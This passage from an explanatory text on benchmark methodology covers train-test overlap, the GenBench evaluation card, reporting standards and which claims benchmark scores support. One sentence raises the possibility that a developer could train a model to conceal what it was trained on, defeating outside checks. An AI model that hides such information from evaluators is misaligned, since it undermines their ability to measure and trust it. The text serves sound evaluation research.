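The compound divergence has the same weakness. Suppose that every "Who" question in the withheld column above is about *Inception* and every "Did" question is about *Goldfinger*. If pairs of question form and film also counted as compounds, with equal weight, the divergence would fall from 1 to 0.5, because these pairs are the same in training and test. The choice of notation also matters. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share an SQL query but have different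 formulas in another notation for the same dataset. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used those formulas, splitting by query had little effect on accuracy.

The best protection is to fix the unit before seeing any results. An author who plans to claim that a model can write new queries should first decide what makes a query new. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises defining precisely what an evaluation measures before running it, since this limits the claims that evaluators can make afterwards. Authors can still choose a flattering unit in advance, so they should publish the overlap at several units, along with the data or the generator.

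Coverage also requires a stated method for getting from the training examples to the answer, which the objection omits. Every word of "jump around right twice" occurs in training, but a program also needs the rules for combining the words to produce the actions, and those rules are what the test is about. For bAbI's first task, a table of sentences and the rule of using the latest one are enough. A looser unit of overlap, such as a single word, leaves more for the rest of the method to do. The overlap is a serious problem for the benchmark if a simple program can do the rest, but if the program has to contain the whole grammar, calling the test covered means only that someone who knows the grammar could pass it.

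### What to report

Hupkes and colleagues offer a standard way to describe a test of generalisation. Their GenBench taxonomy has five parts, and researchers can mark their choices on a one-page evaluation card. The table applies the taxonomy to two tests. The first uses a network trained from scratch on SCAN's "jump" split, and the second uses a language model with private training data that answers new mixtures of bAbI tasks.

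| Part of the card | Options | "Jump" split | New bAbI mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness | cognitive | intrinsic |
| Type of generalisation | compositional, structural, task, language, domain, robustness | compositional | compositional |
| Type of shift | covariate, label, full, assumed | covariate | assumed |
| Source of the shift | natural, split natural data, generated shift, fully generated | fully generated | generated shift |
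| Where the shift occurs | between which stages of training and testing | training and test | pre-training and test |

A test with an intrinsic motivation checks whether a model learned the intended task. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. In a label shift, the same inputs have different answers, and in a full shift both the inputs and the answers change. An assumed shift is one that researchers have not checked, often because they have no access to the training data. The new bAbI mixtures are an assumed shift because the model may already have trained on similar ones.

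The card records the kind of difference between training and test but not its size, so an author should add the coverage figures. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers should publish such figures whenever they report results on public tests, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. They counted a developer as adequate if it released its training data, or gave a specific overlap figure and clearly explained the method. Only nine of 30 models with results published before September 2024 met this standard.

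Outsiders can try to infer overlap from a model's behaviour, for example by checking whether it can complete a test question from its opening words. Zhang and colleagues consider such methods a useful cross-check but no substitute for the data, partly because a developer could train a model not to reveal what it was trained on.

Official guidance has begun to address these problems. In January 2026, NIST published a draft on benchmark tests of language models, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An international network that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union built on that draft in its own guidance, which *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes as the network's first best-practice document. The network's guidance advises evaluators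 to inspect test items, prefer varied ones and use enough of them. It also warns that training on a benchmark's contents or format may raise a model's score, and recommends keeping questions or answers private. Keeping them private gives a synthetic benchmark little protection if its generator is public, because anyone can produce nearly identical questions.

### Which claims does the evidence support?

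The table matches kinds of evidence with the strongest claim each can support. The last column gives a reason not to claim more.

| Evidence | Strongest claim | Why not more |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a random split, coverage unknown | The model fits this generator's random split. | Filling in known templates was enough for 80% on Advising. |
| High score on a random split where lookup baselines fail | The model does more than those baselines can. | It may still depend on familiar combinations. |
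| High score on items that are uncovered at a unit fixed in advance | The model handles examples from this generator that are new at that unit. | New query patterns in CFQ consisted mostly of familiar combinations. |
| High scores on several withheld-combination splits | The model recombines familiar parts in the ways tested. | A network scored 98% on "jump around right" but 2.5% when "around right" was new with every verb. |
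| High score with longer stories or more objects | The model's ability extends to the sizes tested. | EntNet made no errors at 40 steps but had an 8% error rate at 80. |
| High score on another generator's tasks, without training on them | The model transfers to that generator. | Both generators may use simple, unambiguous language. |
| High score when people reword the same tasks | The model copes with human wording of these tasks. | People also ask for things that the generator never includes. |
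| High score on people's own questions | The model transfers to questions of that kind. | Other people may ask different kinds of question. |

A model can meet these conditions in any order. It might understand people's wording very well and still fail on longer stories, so each claim needs its own evidence. For a large language model with private training data, the rows about new items and combinations require evidence that those items and combinations were absent from training. Without that evidence, the shift between training and test data is only assumed.

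Agreement with another benchmark, such as that between Dyna-bAbI's mixtures and SQuAD, supports only the claim that a test is useful for comparing methods.

The table also concerns single trained models. Hupkes and colleagues distinguish tests of one model from tests of the training procedure that produced it. To claim that transformers in general can or cannot recombine familiar parts, researchers need several training runs. They also need more than one training set, as experiments that added verbs to SCAN showed.
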